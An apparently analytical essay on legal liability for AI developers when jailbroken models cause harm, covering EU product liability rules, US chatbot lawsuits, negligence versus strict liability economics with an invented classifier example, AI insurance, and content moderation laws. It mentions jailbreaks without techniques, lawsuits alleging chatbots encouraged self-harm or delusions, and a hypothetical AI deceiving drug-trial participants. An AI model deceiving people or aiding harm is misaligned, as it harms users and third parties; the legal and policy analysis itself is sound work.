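The basic test has hardly changed. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, and the directive lists more examples of these than before, including the product's ability to learn and any relevant cybersecurity requirements. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose. This should worry companies that sell separate filters for AI models,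 because their customers paid them to prevent jailbreaks. The list does not include whether the producer could have avoided the danger, so the disagreement between English judges could recur in any member state.

Courts must also consider reasonably foreseeable use, which includes some misuse. But the recitals give mild examples, such as misuse by a child or an inattentive machine operator, and one refers to "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". Jailbreaking a model to build a weapon is not lawful. However, under Article 13, a third party's contribution to the damage does not reduce the producer's liability, and the recitals give the example of someone who exploits a security vulnerability. The claimant must therefore first persuade the court that the model was less safe than the public could expect. If the claimant succeeds, the developer cannot reduce its liability by pointing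 to the attacker's involvement.

Under the old rules, a producer could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on sale. That defence no longer applies when the defect comes from software that the manufacturer still controls, or from the lack of a safety update that it could have supplied. The developer of a hosted model can change it at any time, so the developer stays responsible for as long as the model runs. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own commercial product can be liable for the software's defects.

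The new rules on evidence may help claimants most. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the developer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect if the product breached a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the harm in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove a defect or its link to the damage, the court must presume it if the claimant shows that it is likely. The recitals give the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system.

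The developer can rebut all these presumptions, but only with evidence. A company that answered a European disclosure order the way OpenAI allegedly answered California's subpoenas would risk a finding that its product was defective.

The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of private data. Only people can claim under it, so a company that loses its network to an AI-assisted attack would need to rely on another law, and so would a person whose only loss is financial.

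### Can a developer say that nobody could have known?

Under the development risk defence, a producer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The Court of Justice interpreted an earlier version in *Commission v United Kingdom* (C-300/95, 1997), after the European Commission complained that the British Act excused any producer who met the standards of its own industry. The Court found no conflict with the directive because British judges could still read the Act strictly. It held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, whatever the producer or its competitors knew. The Advocate General gave research published only in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal as an example of knowledge that might not be accessible to a European producer.

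The blood authorities relied on this defence too. They knew that some blood was infected, but argued that they could not tell which bags. Burton held that the defence no longer applies once the general risk is known. A producer that keeps supplying the product must then accept responsibility for the injuries, through insurance if necessary. The Queen's Bench Division judgment also discusses a German case in which a mineral water bottle exploded because of a crack that no inspection could reliably find. Germany's highest civil court rejected the defence because the danger of such bottles was well known.

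Other judges have been more generous to suppliers. A court in Amsterdam accepted the defence from a blood supplier that had no practical way to detect a recent HIV infection in a donation. Australia's Federal Court accepted it under a similar statute for oysters contaminated with hepatitis A, even though people knew oysters could carry the virus.

On Burton's reading, the defence should fail for a known jailbreak that the developer cannot prevent, because the test is whether the defect could be discovered, not whether it could be fixed. On the Amsterdam court's reading, the developer could argue that no filter was able to recognise the harmful request. A new jailbreak is harder to classify. The developer will describe the defect as one weakness that nobody had found, while the claimant will describe it as the model's general vulnerability to jailbreaks, which developers have documented. The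 claimant's description seems closer to how Burton and the German judges reasoned. The developer would have a stronger defence if the harm came from a capability that the best available tests could not have found.

The new directive makes the defence harder to use for hosted models. The developer has to consider what people could discover while it still controlled the model, not only at release. If researchers publish a jailbreak in February, the developer can hardly claim in May that it was undiscoverable. Member states may also remove the defence for specific categories of product if they can justify this in the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded the defence under the old directive.

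### Chatbots in American courts

The United States has no equivalent federal rule. Ayanian notes in *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* that American courts have typically treated software as a service, which would put it outside strict product liability.

The first important ruling came in a case brought by Megan Garcia. Her 14-year-old son died by suicide in February 2024 after becoming intensely attached to a Character.AI chatbot, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025). In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. The ruling only allowed the case to continue, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial.

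In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide argue that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect. Ayanian describes two similar suits, one about a man who killed his mother and then himself. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*, a man who survived a suicide attempt claims defective design and inadequate warning, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his delusion that he was Jesus Christ.

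Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026. The complaint, *Office of the Attorney General, State of Florida vs. OpenAI Global, LLC* (2026), alleges that ChatGPT's design is defective under every common test. According to the state, ordinary users do not expect a chatbot to suggest violence or self-harm, and the dangers outweigh the benefits. As evidence of danger, the state cites the defendants' own warnings that AI could cause human extinction. It also argues that OpenAI could have chosen a safer design, though after *Aubin* it may not need to prove this. The argument is weak because the state mainly proposes a chatbot "without the harm-causing features" and more safety testing, neither of which is a design an engineer could build.

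These suits mostly concern what a chatbot told its users, where the consumer expectations test is fairly easy to apply. Even if the claimants win, the rulings may not help someone harmed by an attacker who used an expert jailbreak.

Legislators could decide whether AI is a product without waiting for the courts. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products under federal law. A Rhode Island bill from the same year, S0358, went further. According to AI Frontiers, it would make developers liable to injured non-users if the model's behaviour would have been negligent or intentional in a human, even if the developer had taken considerable care. Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously.

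### Harm caused by the user

A developer that faces an American lawsuit over a jailbreak will blame the person who carried it out. An unforeseeable crime can break the legal link between a product and an injury, but a foreseeable one often does not, especially if the failed precaution was meant to prevent it. For example, the maker of a faulty lock can't defend it by saying that a burglar opened the door. Developers install classifiers because they expect some users to seek help with serious crimes, so they would struggle to call such an attempt unforeseeable.

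A lock is not defective merely because a skilled burglar can open it, so the effort behind a jailbreak should matter a good deal. The GAO's investigators used common techniques, which suggests a problem with the safeguards. If a team of experts needs months to find a jailbreak, a court could reasonably conclude that the safeguard was as good as anyone could expect and that the attackers alone were to blame.

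### Liability without a defect

Some activities are so dangerous that the people who carry them out must pay for the resulting harm even if nothing was defective and they took every reasonable precaution. Blasting with dynamite is the usual example. Courts applying the Restatement (Second) consider how great the risk is, how severe the harm would be, and whether reasonable care could eliminate the danger. They also consider whether the activity is common, whether it suits the location, and how valuable it is to the community. A risk that nobody can eliminate is a reason to impose liability under this doctrine, but it can help excuse the producer under comment k.

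In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), Judge Richard Posner refused to hold a manufacturer strictly liable for shipping a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway car near Chicago. He reasoned that ordinary care could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was adequate. AI developers could not easily use this argument, since they say that no amount of care can prevent every jailbreak.

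They could argue instead that chatbots are in common use. Florida itself alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. A court might reply that using a chatbot is common but releasing a model with exceptional hacking or biological skills is not, because only a few companies do it. The court would still need evidence that such a release remains highly dangerous even when the developer takes reasonable care.

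If a court did apply the doctrine, a developer might not escape liability by blaming the attacker. In *Yukon Equipment v. Fireman's Fund Insurance* (1978), thieves broke into an explosives store near Anchorage and blew it up to hide their theft. Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the companies responsible for the store were strictly liable for the damage to nearby buildings, because it did not consider the thieves' behaviour extraordinary enough to excuse the companies. By the same reasoning, a developer could owe compensation for an attack that it could have prevented only by withholding the model.

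American courts have been reluctant to extend the doctrine, however, and have mostly refused to apply it to companies that sell guns, because the danger comes from what buyers do with the guns. A developer that publishes a model's weights could compare itself to a gun company. The comparison is less convincing for a hosted model, because the developer produces each answer on its own servers.

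## How does each standard change what a developer does?

A liability rule determines who pays after an injury and affects how companies behave beforehand. A developer that must pay for the harm from every jailbreak may choose different safeguards from one that pays only if it was careless, and may offer its model to fewer people. Economists worked out most of the theory decades ago, using examples about cars and railways. The theory applies fairly well to AI, except for its assumption that a company can pay for whatever damage it causes.

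### Care and activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much they do it. A driver can slow down or make fewer trips. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing after an accident and so has no financial reason to skip a pointless trip, even though every extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, the driver pays for each injury and so considers that risk when deciding whether to go.

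The same reasoning applies to companies. Suppose a company takes care x over each unit it sells. Let c(x) be the cost of producing a unit with that much care, and l(x) the expected harm to strangers from that unit. The best level of care minimises c(x) + l(x). A strictly liable company pays both amounts, so it chooses that level. If courts demand the same level under negligence, the company also chooses it, because if it took less care it would have to pay l(x) as well.

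The two rules therefore lead to equal care but different prices. In a competitive market, the strictly liable company charges c(x) + l(x), while the careful company under negligence charges only c(x). The careful company's customers buy too much because the price leaves out the harm to strangers.

Courts could correct this by asking whether the defendant did too much of the activity, but they would have to decide how many miles a person should drive or how much an industry should produce. A court that can judge whether a developer tested its classifier properly would still struggle to say how many people should have had access to the model. Shavell adds that a court that can judge only care should usually demand slightly more care than is ideal, since the extra cost discourages some of the activity.

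His model rests on simplifying assumptions: companies care only about average gains and losses, lawsuits cost nothing, courts can identify proper care, and it does not matter who ends up richer or poorer. In the simplest version, victims cannot protect themselves. When they can, no liability rule gives both sides the right incentives, because that would require each side to bear the whole loss. A business hit by an AI-assisted attack might have left its software unpatched for months, so strict liability would need a defence based on the victim's own carelessness.

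It also matters whether the victim is a customer. When customers understand a product's risks, they treat them as part of its price, and negligence works as well as strict liability. Some chatbot users may understand the risks this well, but a stranger attacked with a jailbroken model's help never chose to take them. Shavell's *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (2018) objects to courts confining strict liability to unusual activities, a practice that favours developers of popular chatbots.

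### One classifier with four settings

In an invented example, a model receives a million requests, of which 1,000 are malicious. Each malicious request that gets through causes $2,000 of harm on average, and each blocked legitimate request costs the user $5. Classifier setting A misses 20% of malicious requests and blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. Setting B misses 5% and blocks 1%, C misses 1% and blocks 10%, and D blocks everything.

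| Setting | Cost of missed harm | Cost of overblocking | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 × $2,000 = $400,000 | 999 × $5 = $4,995 | $404,995 |
| B | 50 × $2,000 = $100,000 | 9,990 × $5 = $49,950 | $149,950 |
| C | 10 × $2,000 = $20,000 | 99,900 × $5 = $499,500 | $519,500 |
| D | $0 | 999,000 × $5 = $4,995,000 | $4,995,000 |

B is the best setting for society. Under Hand's formula, reasonable care requires the developer to move from A to B, which prevents $300,000 of harm and costs users $44,955. It does not require moving further to C, which would prevent another $80,000 of harm but cost users $449,550.

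A law that demands a guarantee leaves the developer only D, which costs society 33 times as much as B. D also costs more than twice as much as having no classifier, in which case all 1,000 malicious requests would cause $2 million in harm. Strict liability is much less drastic because the developer can stay at B and pay $100,000 for the requests the classifier missed.

If a state-of-the-art duty counted only missed harm, then once one company used C, every competitor would have to use it too, at an extra cost to society of $369,550 per million requests.

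Strict liability also gives a developer more reason to do research than negligence does. Suppose a new classifier could cut misses from 5% to 1% without blocking more legitimate requests. A strictly liable developer would save $80,000 in damages per million requests. Under negligence, a developer already at B owes no damages, so it would save nothing by using the new classifier until courts began to require it.

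At B, missed harm averages 10 cents per request. A strictly liable developer would add this to its price, and people would stop making requests they value at less than the full cost. But this part of Shavell's argument is weaker for AI than for driving, because the same attackers may send the same 1,000 malicious requests however many ordinary people use the model. The developer's more important choice is whether to offer a dangerous capability at all, and to whom. Strict liability affects that choice too, because the developer pays for harm it could have prevented only by withholding the capability.

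### When the developer does not bear users' losses

In the example so far, the developer cares about overblocking as much as its users do. But a blocked request might cost a user $5 and the developer only 50 cents in lost earnings. Under strict liability, B would then cost the developer $100,000 in damages and $4,995 in lost earnings, or $104,995 in total. C would cost it $20,000 and $49,950, or $69,950 in total. The developer would choose C, although C costs society over three times as much as B.

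Strict liability makes the developer pay for missed harm, but nobody makes it pay for overblocking. A negligence court that counted users' losses correctly would do better here. It would accept B, and the developer would stay there because it would lose $4,995 at B and $49,950 at C. This is an important and perhaps common exception to the usual view that strict liability gives better incentives, since the people who benefit from a vaccine researcher's work, for example, are mostly not the developer's customers.

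The best setting also depends on how serious the harm is. If each miss costs $20,000 instead of $2,000, B costs society $1,049,950 (50 × $20,000 + $49,950) and C costs $699,500 (10 × $20,000 + $499,500), so C is best. C becomes better than B at about $11,200 per miss, and blocking everything becomes best only above about $450,000. A single standard for all harmful requests would therefore be too strict for some and too lenient for others. A legislature could sensibly require much stricter settings for biological weapons than for minor fraud, and could justify banning some capabilities.

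### Uncertain standards

Developers can't know in advance which setting a court will accept. Suppose again that a blocked request costs the developer 50 cents and each miss causes $2,000 of harm. A court applying negligence would certainly accept C, but would find B inadequate with probability p. B then has an expected cost to the developer of $4,995 + p × $100,000, while C costs $49,950. The developer moves to C once p exceeds about 45% ($44,955 ÷ $100,000), so it can choose C even when a court would probably accept B.

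If the developer bore the full $5 per blocked request, it would never move to C, because that would cost an extra $449,550 to avoid at most $100,000 in damages. Vague law causes the most overblocking when the developer loses little by refusing its users.

In *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (1985), a working paper for the Federal Trade Commission, Calfee and Craswell found that uncertainty can lead companies to take too little care or too much. A company that may escape liability has less reason to be careful. But extra care also improves its chance of paying nothing, which can make a precaution worth more to the company than to society. They returned to the problem in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (1986).

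In their notation, x is how risky the company's behaviour is, L(x) is the expected harm, and F(x) is the probability that a court finds the company liable. At the ideal level x*, the company's incentive to take more risk is

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

where L′ and F′ are the rates at which harm and the probability of liability rise with x. The part before the minus sign reflects the chance of escaping liability, and the part after it reflects the benefit of making liability less likely. If the result is positive, the company takes too little care. If it is negative, the company takes too much.

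Calfee and Craswell show that companies can take too much care even when courts are equally likely to be too strict or too lenient. In their example, companies are most likely to take too little care when the ideal risk is close to zero. The ideal risk is very low for weapons of mass destruction, so a vague rule about them could lead developers to take too little care.

One of their remedies is to charge a careless company only for the harm that proper care would have prevented. If a court decided that the developer should have used C, it would award damages for the 40 requests that C would have stopped, not all 50 that B missed. The maximum damages fall to $80,000, and the developer stays at B unless p exceeds about 56%. Courts could apply this remedy to AI more easily than to most accidents, because an expert can often run the same prompt through the stricter setting to see whether that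 setting would have blocked it.

A legislature can also reduce the uncertainty itself. According to *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), more uncertainty makes companies worse off when enforcers concentrate on the worst violations. Developers facing such a regulator would have good reason to prefer a clear rule.

### Harm beyond the company's means

Each rule works badly when the damage is greater than what the company owns. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose a developer with $50 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss to society is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its expected loss is $50 million a year. A precaution that removed the whole risk for $100 million a year would be well worth it for society but not for the developer.

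Negligence can work slightly better than strict liability in this situation. Suppose a precaution costs $40 million a year and halves the risk. Under strict liability, the developer would pay $40 million and still expect to lose $25 million. That total of $65 million is more than the $50 million it expects to lose without the precaution, so it would not take it. Under negligence, if the precaution amounts to reasonable care, taking it removes the developer's liability entirely, so the developer would spend $40 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. But the developer would not spend $60 million under either rule, even though halving the risk is worth $500 million to society.

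Compulsory insurance could help because the insurer would have to pay some of what the developer cannot. But it also weakens the developer's incentive to be careful, which economists call moral hazard. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers reduce harm overall only when they counteract this effect, for example by charging riskier companies more, monitoring them, or refusing to cover companies that lack certain safeguards. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, so he has a stake in the subject, but he also describes insurers that competed on price and encouraged box-ticking.

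He thinks the ordinary market is unlikely to do this well for frontier AI. He recommends a narrow legal requirement to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a specialised insurer that the developers own together. Joint ownership would give them a reason to check one another's safeguards, because each would help pay for the others' disasters. A developer could not meet the requirement by insuring itself through a subsidiary.

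Insurers, by contrast, appeared in July to be preparing to exclude AI risks, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026). By November, such exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers are able to cover. Anthropic’s insurance had not fully paid for a $1.5 billion copyright settlement.

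*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) adapts a classic list of criteria for an insurable risk, including losses that are random and limited in size, and a premium acceptable to both sides. Jailbreaks meet these criteria poorly. Attackers choose when to strike, and one universal jailbreak can work against every customer of the same model on the same day, so an insurer might face thousands of claims at once.

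The United States solved a similar problem for nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) describes the Act's three layers. Ordinary insurers cover roughly the first $500 million of damage, the nuclear industry together covers about the next $13 billion, and the government takes responsibility for the rest. The paper recommends a similar arrangement for AI, in which the government would require security measures or contributions in return. This would protect victims better than a lawsuit against a bankrupt company. But the largest technology companies could pay far more than $13.5 billion, so a limit at that level would needlessly weaken their incentives.

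### Damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants developers to bear the whole risk. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a company that carries out all the standard training and tests before someone jailbreaks its model and uses it to run a huge internet scam. Under negligence, the company would probably owe nothing, even if its engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. Weil would make the company strictly liable by treating frontier AI development as an abnormally dangerous activity.

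Some catastrophes would be too large for anyone to pay for. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) proposes charging developers for the risk of such catastrophes before they happen, through punitive damages (damages beyond the victim's actual loss) in cases that could easily have been much worse. For example, an AI system running a drug trial might deceive 100 people into taking part, causing each of them $100,000 of harm. If a jury found that releasing the system also carried a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the expected loss from that risk would be $2 billion. Divided among the 100 victims, that would be $20 million each in punitive damages, in addition to compensation for their injuries.

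American law would have to change considerably to allow this. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and the award in this example is 200 times the victim's actual loss. The Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the actual loss would be constitutional. Weil accepts that these barriers are formidable, but he thinks courts or legislatures could remove the malice requirement.

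The proposal also needs enough near misses. If 1,000 occur for every trillion-dollar catastrophe, each has to carry about $1 billion in punitive damages, which a large developer could pay. If only ten occur, each has to carry $100 billion. Weil said in AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) that insurance policies tend to stop at around $10 billion, so a $100 billion award would bankrupt many developers and could not give them the right incentive.

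Weil concedes in the discussion of *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk* that developers might also learn to prevent the near misses without doing much to prevent a catastrophe. A company could train its model never to deceive people in drug trials without changing the model's underlying tendency to deceive. He would therefore impose the largest punitive damages where preventing the smaller harm would also have reduced the catastrophic risk. Trout replies in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that harms so closely related to the catastrophic risk may be hard to find. Trout would have the government act as insurer of last resort, charge developers a fee for the risk, and spend the money on research to reduce it.

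Weil also wants developers to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increase. A developer that could not persuade an insurer or its investors to cover the risk could not release the model. This may be the most practical part of his plan because it works before anyone is hurt and does not depend on near misses. It is also close to a licensing system run by insurers, who currently seem more inclined to avoid AI than to supervise it.

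### What juries would have to decide

Juries would have a difficult job under several of these rules. The policy organisation Fathom objects that judges and jurors without expertise set the standard of care only after an injury, possibly ten years after the developer made its decisions. By then the field has changed so much that other companies can learn little from the verdict about what to do. Jurors who know that a jailbreak caused a disaster may also find it hard to believe that it once looked unlikely.

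This is mainly a criticism of negligence. Under strict liability, the jury does not have to decide what a careful developer would have done, which Weil counts as an advantage. But the punitive damages he proposes bring the problem back, because the jury has to estimate the probability of a catastrophe that never happened. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, he proposes that the jury use the estimate a reasonable person would have made with the information the developer had or should have had. He adds that the failure gives the jury useful evidence about the system.

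Weil told AXRP that jurors can be wrong in individual cases as long as their errors average out. This is mostly right for the size of an award, because a company that cares about averages will respond to the expected amount. But a company cannot pay more than it owns. If juries are as likely to set damages far too high as far too low, bankruptcy will limit what the company pays on the highest awards, and the average payment will be too small.

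Jurors may also adjust their findings to get the result they want. Some American states award nothing to a victim who was mostly to blame, while others only reduce the award. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) cites research by Best and Donohue showing that juries in states with such a cut-off were less likely to assign victims more than half the blame. The paper also cites a study by Hans that found no support for the simple idea that juries punish companies for being rich.

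### Useful services that disappear

Weil argues that strict liability slows innovation only when a developer's expected liability begins to rival the benefits of its system, which is when society should want it to slow down. That is true if the developer receives most of those benefits. If it receives a tenth of them, as in the example with 50 cents and $5, it will leave the market much too early. The developer would lose $499,500 in earnings by shutting down the service, so it prefers to shut down once each miss costs more than about $45,000. Society would be better off keeping the service at setting C until each miss costs about $450,000.

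The developer might avoid this by raising its price, since users who value a request at $5 may pay more than they do now. It can do so if all its competitors face the same liability, but not if users can switch to a foreign model whose developer has no assets a court could seize. It also cannot charge people who benefit without using the model, such as patients who receive a drug the model helped develop.

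Weil prefers to encourage benefits of this kind through grants, tax credits and prizes rather than weaker liability, because they reward useful work without excusing harm. In theory, a government could pay developers $4.50 for each legitimate request they answer in such a field. But it would have to know which requests were legitimate, and developers use the classifier because nobody can reliably tell.

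A negligence rule would keep the service running at between $45,000 and $450,000 per miss, provided courts accepted C as reasonable care. The victims of the ten remaining misses would then receive nothing from the developer. A legislature could pay them from a public fund or a levy on all developers.

Insurers could cause a similar retreat even where the law is lenient. If a hospital's insurance excludes harm from AI, the hospital may stop using a model that makes its patients safer on average. In *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, Allen (2026) wants the US government to help build a working AI insurance market, and he expects good insurance to speed up adoption.

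## What did content moderation mandates show?

Legislators were requiring online platforms to remove harmful content years before they turned their attention to AI models. Like AI vendors, platforms rely on classifiers and face unequal consequences for different errors. A regulator may fine a platform for missing an illegal post, but the platform usually loses little when it removes a lawful one. Some laws require best efforts, others set deadlines or regulate the platform's whole system, and one recent court ruling comes close to requiring a result.

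### Best efforts, with a ban on overblocking

Article 17 of the EU's 2019 copyright directive applies to services like YouTube, where users upload large amounts of copyrighted material. If someone uploads a song without permission, the platform itself is liable unless it can show that it took certain steps. According to the text in *Measures to achieve a well-functioning marketplace for copyright*, it must have tried to get a licence and made "best efforts to ensure the unavailability" of works that rightholders have identified, judged by "high industry standards of professional diligence". Once a rightholder sends a proper notice, the platform must also remove the work quickly and make best efforts to stop people uploading it again.

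This is a duty of conduct that the platform has to prove it met. What the platform must do depends on its size, the kind of material and the cost of suitable tools. Young companies with low turnover have lighter duties.

The German version of the directive requires "all" efforts and the Italian one "maximum" efforts, which sound stricter than the English "best efforts". Wolters Kluwer's *Assessing the translations of Article 17 DCDSM* warns that such differences can confuse the member states that have to write the directive into national law.

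Poland asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the filtering duty. It argued that algorithms would decide which uploads were unlawful before anyone had seen them, and would block lawful ones too. In *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022), the Court accepted much of this argument. It found that automatic filters restrict freedom of expression and that large platforms could not comply without them because, as IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022) notes, no valid alternative seemed to exist.

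The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the duty anyway because Article 17(7) provides that cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not make lawful uploads, such as parodies and quotations, unavailable. The Court read this as a duty of result, so a platform must actually keep lawful uploads available, while it owes only best efforts against infringement. The Court repeated that a filter that cannot adequately tell lawful from unlawful content is incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block an upload if the platform would first have to make its own legal assessment of whether the upload is unlawful.

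The ruling thus made overblocking a breach of the law in its own right. A cautious platform could no longer safely use a filter that blocked everything doubtful and accept the loss of parodies as part of complying.

Read literally, this duty of result is impossible to meet, because every filter blocks some lawful uploads. The Advocate General in the case had suggested a more practical reading. Under his reading, a negligible number of wrongly blocked uploads would be acceptable, but the error rate should be as low as possible, and platforms should not filter kinds of work for which current technology makes too many mistakes. The Court gave no figure for an acceptable error rate, though the word "adequately" leaves room for his reading.

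The digital rights group EFF doubts that the ruling will change much, because the risk of liability will still push platforms towards error-prone filters. Rightholders can afford to sue, while a user whose parody is removed will probably just file a complaint. The European Commission's non-binding 2021 guidance arguably added to that pressure. Under it, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports, a platform that ignores information from rightholders should be presumed to have broken its duty until it proves otherwise.

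Germany tried to make the protection for users easier to apply. Its law presumes that an upload is lawful if it uses less than half of somebody else's work, combines it with other material, and either takes very little or is marked by the user as permitted. "Very little" means up to 15 seconds of film or sound, 160 characters of text or 125 kilobytes of an image. The platform generally must leave such an upload online until it has dealt with any complaint. A computer can check most of these limits, so the platform does not have to judge whether an upload is a parody.

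### Deadlines

From January 2018, Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) applied in full to social networks with at least two million registered users in the country. Networks had to remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint and most other unlawful posts within seven days.

Missing one of these deadlines did not normally lead to a fine, although they look like duties of result. The Act required an effective procedure for handling complaints, and the justice ministry's guidelines reserved fines, which could reach €50 million, for systemic failures rather than single errors, such as a moderator misjudging a difficult post.

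In practice, the authorities mostly punished failures that were easier to prove. They fined Facebook €2 million in 2019 for undercounting complaints in its public report, and Telegram about €5 million in 2022, partly because it had no proper way to submit complaints. They did not open a case against Twitter for systematically failing to remove unlawful posts until 2023. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of NetzDG in 2024.

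In May 2020, the French parliament passed a stricter law, named after its sponsor, Laetitia Avia. Platforms would have had 24 hours to remove manifestly unlawful hate speech after a user's complaint, and one hour to remove terrorist material or child abuse images after an order from the authorities. Each failure would have been a criminal offence.

France's Constitutional Council struck down both deadlines that June, before they took effect. It noted that the 24-hour rule would make platforms assess difficult content without a judge, however many complaints arrived at once, and risk a penalty for every failure, even the first. The Council concluded that platforms would simply remove whatever people reported. It rejected the one-hour rule because officials alone decided what was illegal, and a platform that disagreed had no time to get a court ruling.

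Both laws set a 24-hour deadline for manifestly unlawful posts, so the deadline alone does not explain why one worked tolerably for six years and the other never came into force. It mattered more that only the French law would have punished every error.

The US Congress's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) combines both kinds of duty. It covers intimate images, including AI-generated ones, published without the consent of the person shown. After a valid request, a platform must remove the image "as soon as possible, but not later than 48 hours" and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". A fixed deadline is fair for the reported image because the platform controls whether to delete it. The platform has less control over copies, which people may have posted under other names, so it owes only reasonable efforts to find and remove them. Even the deadline is slightly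 flexible, because the Act penalises a failure to "reasonably comply".

Enforcement began on May 19, 2026. FTC (2026) announced a website for victims' complaints and said its chairman had written to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X, to remind them of the deadline. The FTC also warned 12 companies whose tools digitally undress people in photographs that they appeared to lack any process for removal requests. They could face penalties of up to $53,088 per violation.

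Congress did little to prevent overblocking. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful images in good faith, and it gives the people who posted them no appeal. American Action Forum's *Take It Down Act addressing free speech and privacy concerns* predicts that platforms will remove anything that might qualify, including images reported by people who lie about who is in them. This prediction is based on incentives, not data, but the same prediction led the French judges to reject the Avia law. Congress may have judged that wrongly removing a picture matters much less than leaving an intimate image online. That seems defensible for a narrow category of very harmful images, though an appeals procedure would have placed little burden on victims.

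### Duties about the whole system

The Digital Services Act focuses less on individual posts. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess the risks their services create. Under Article 35, they must then adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" and give particular consideration to the effect on fundamental rights. They must pay for an independent audit every year, and the Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover. Authorities can order a platform to remove particular illegal material, but Article 8 prohibits any general obligation to monitor what users post.

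In December 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million, its first fine under the Act. It objected to X's misleading blue checkmarks, inadequate database of advertisements and obstacles to researchers seeking data. None of these findings required the Commission to decide whether X's moderation was effective, which is much harder to prove.

The UK's Online Safety Act 2023 requires platforms to take "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering the most serious kinds of illegal content. What is proportionate depends on the service's own risk assessment and the provider's size and capacity. Under a safe harbour in the Act, a company counts as complying if it takes the measures recommended in a code of practice from Ofcom, the communications regulator. It may protect its users in other ways, but must then be ready to justify its choice. Platforms must also have particular regard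 to freedom of expression, a weaker protection than the one the Court of Justice found in Article 17.

The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Ofcom's fines in 2025 were far below that, and again were mostly for breaches that were easy to establish. Ofcom fined the message board 4chan £20,000 for not answering requests for information, and the pornography company AVS Group £1 million for inadequate age checks. In January 2026, the Commission and Ofcom both opened harder cases against X over sexualised images that people made with its chatbot, Grok.

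### Australia's reasonable steps

Australia has published the most detailed figures on a duty of this kind. Since December 10, 2025, social media platforms there have had to take "reasonable steps" to prevent children under 16 from having accounts. The online safety regulator, eSafety, focused on ten platforms. They removed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts within days, and more than 300,000 others by March, according to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age* (2026).

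The effect on children was much smaller than those numbers suggest, partly because many children had several accounts and some accounts were no longer in use. In a survey of 898 parents early in 2026, the share whose child had an account fell from 49.7% to 31.3%. About seven in ten children who had been on Instagram, Snapchat or TikTok were still there. In the first results of a larger study, which follows more than 4,000 children and families, the share fell only from 52.4% to 42.1% (eSafety, 2026). The parents' survey may overstate the change, since the larger study also found that some parents had become less aware of what their children do on social media.

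A duty of result would have put every major platform in breach on the first day. eSafety's *Five social media platforms flagged for compliance issues* says that, under the duty Australia chose, the regulator cannot prove a breach just by showing that some children still have accounts. It has to look at the steps available to each platform, their effectiveness and cost, and which ones the platform took. The number of accounts removed does not prove compliance either, because a platform could delete a million accounts and let the same children sign up again.

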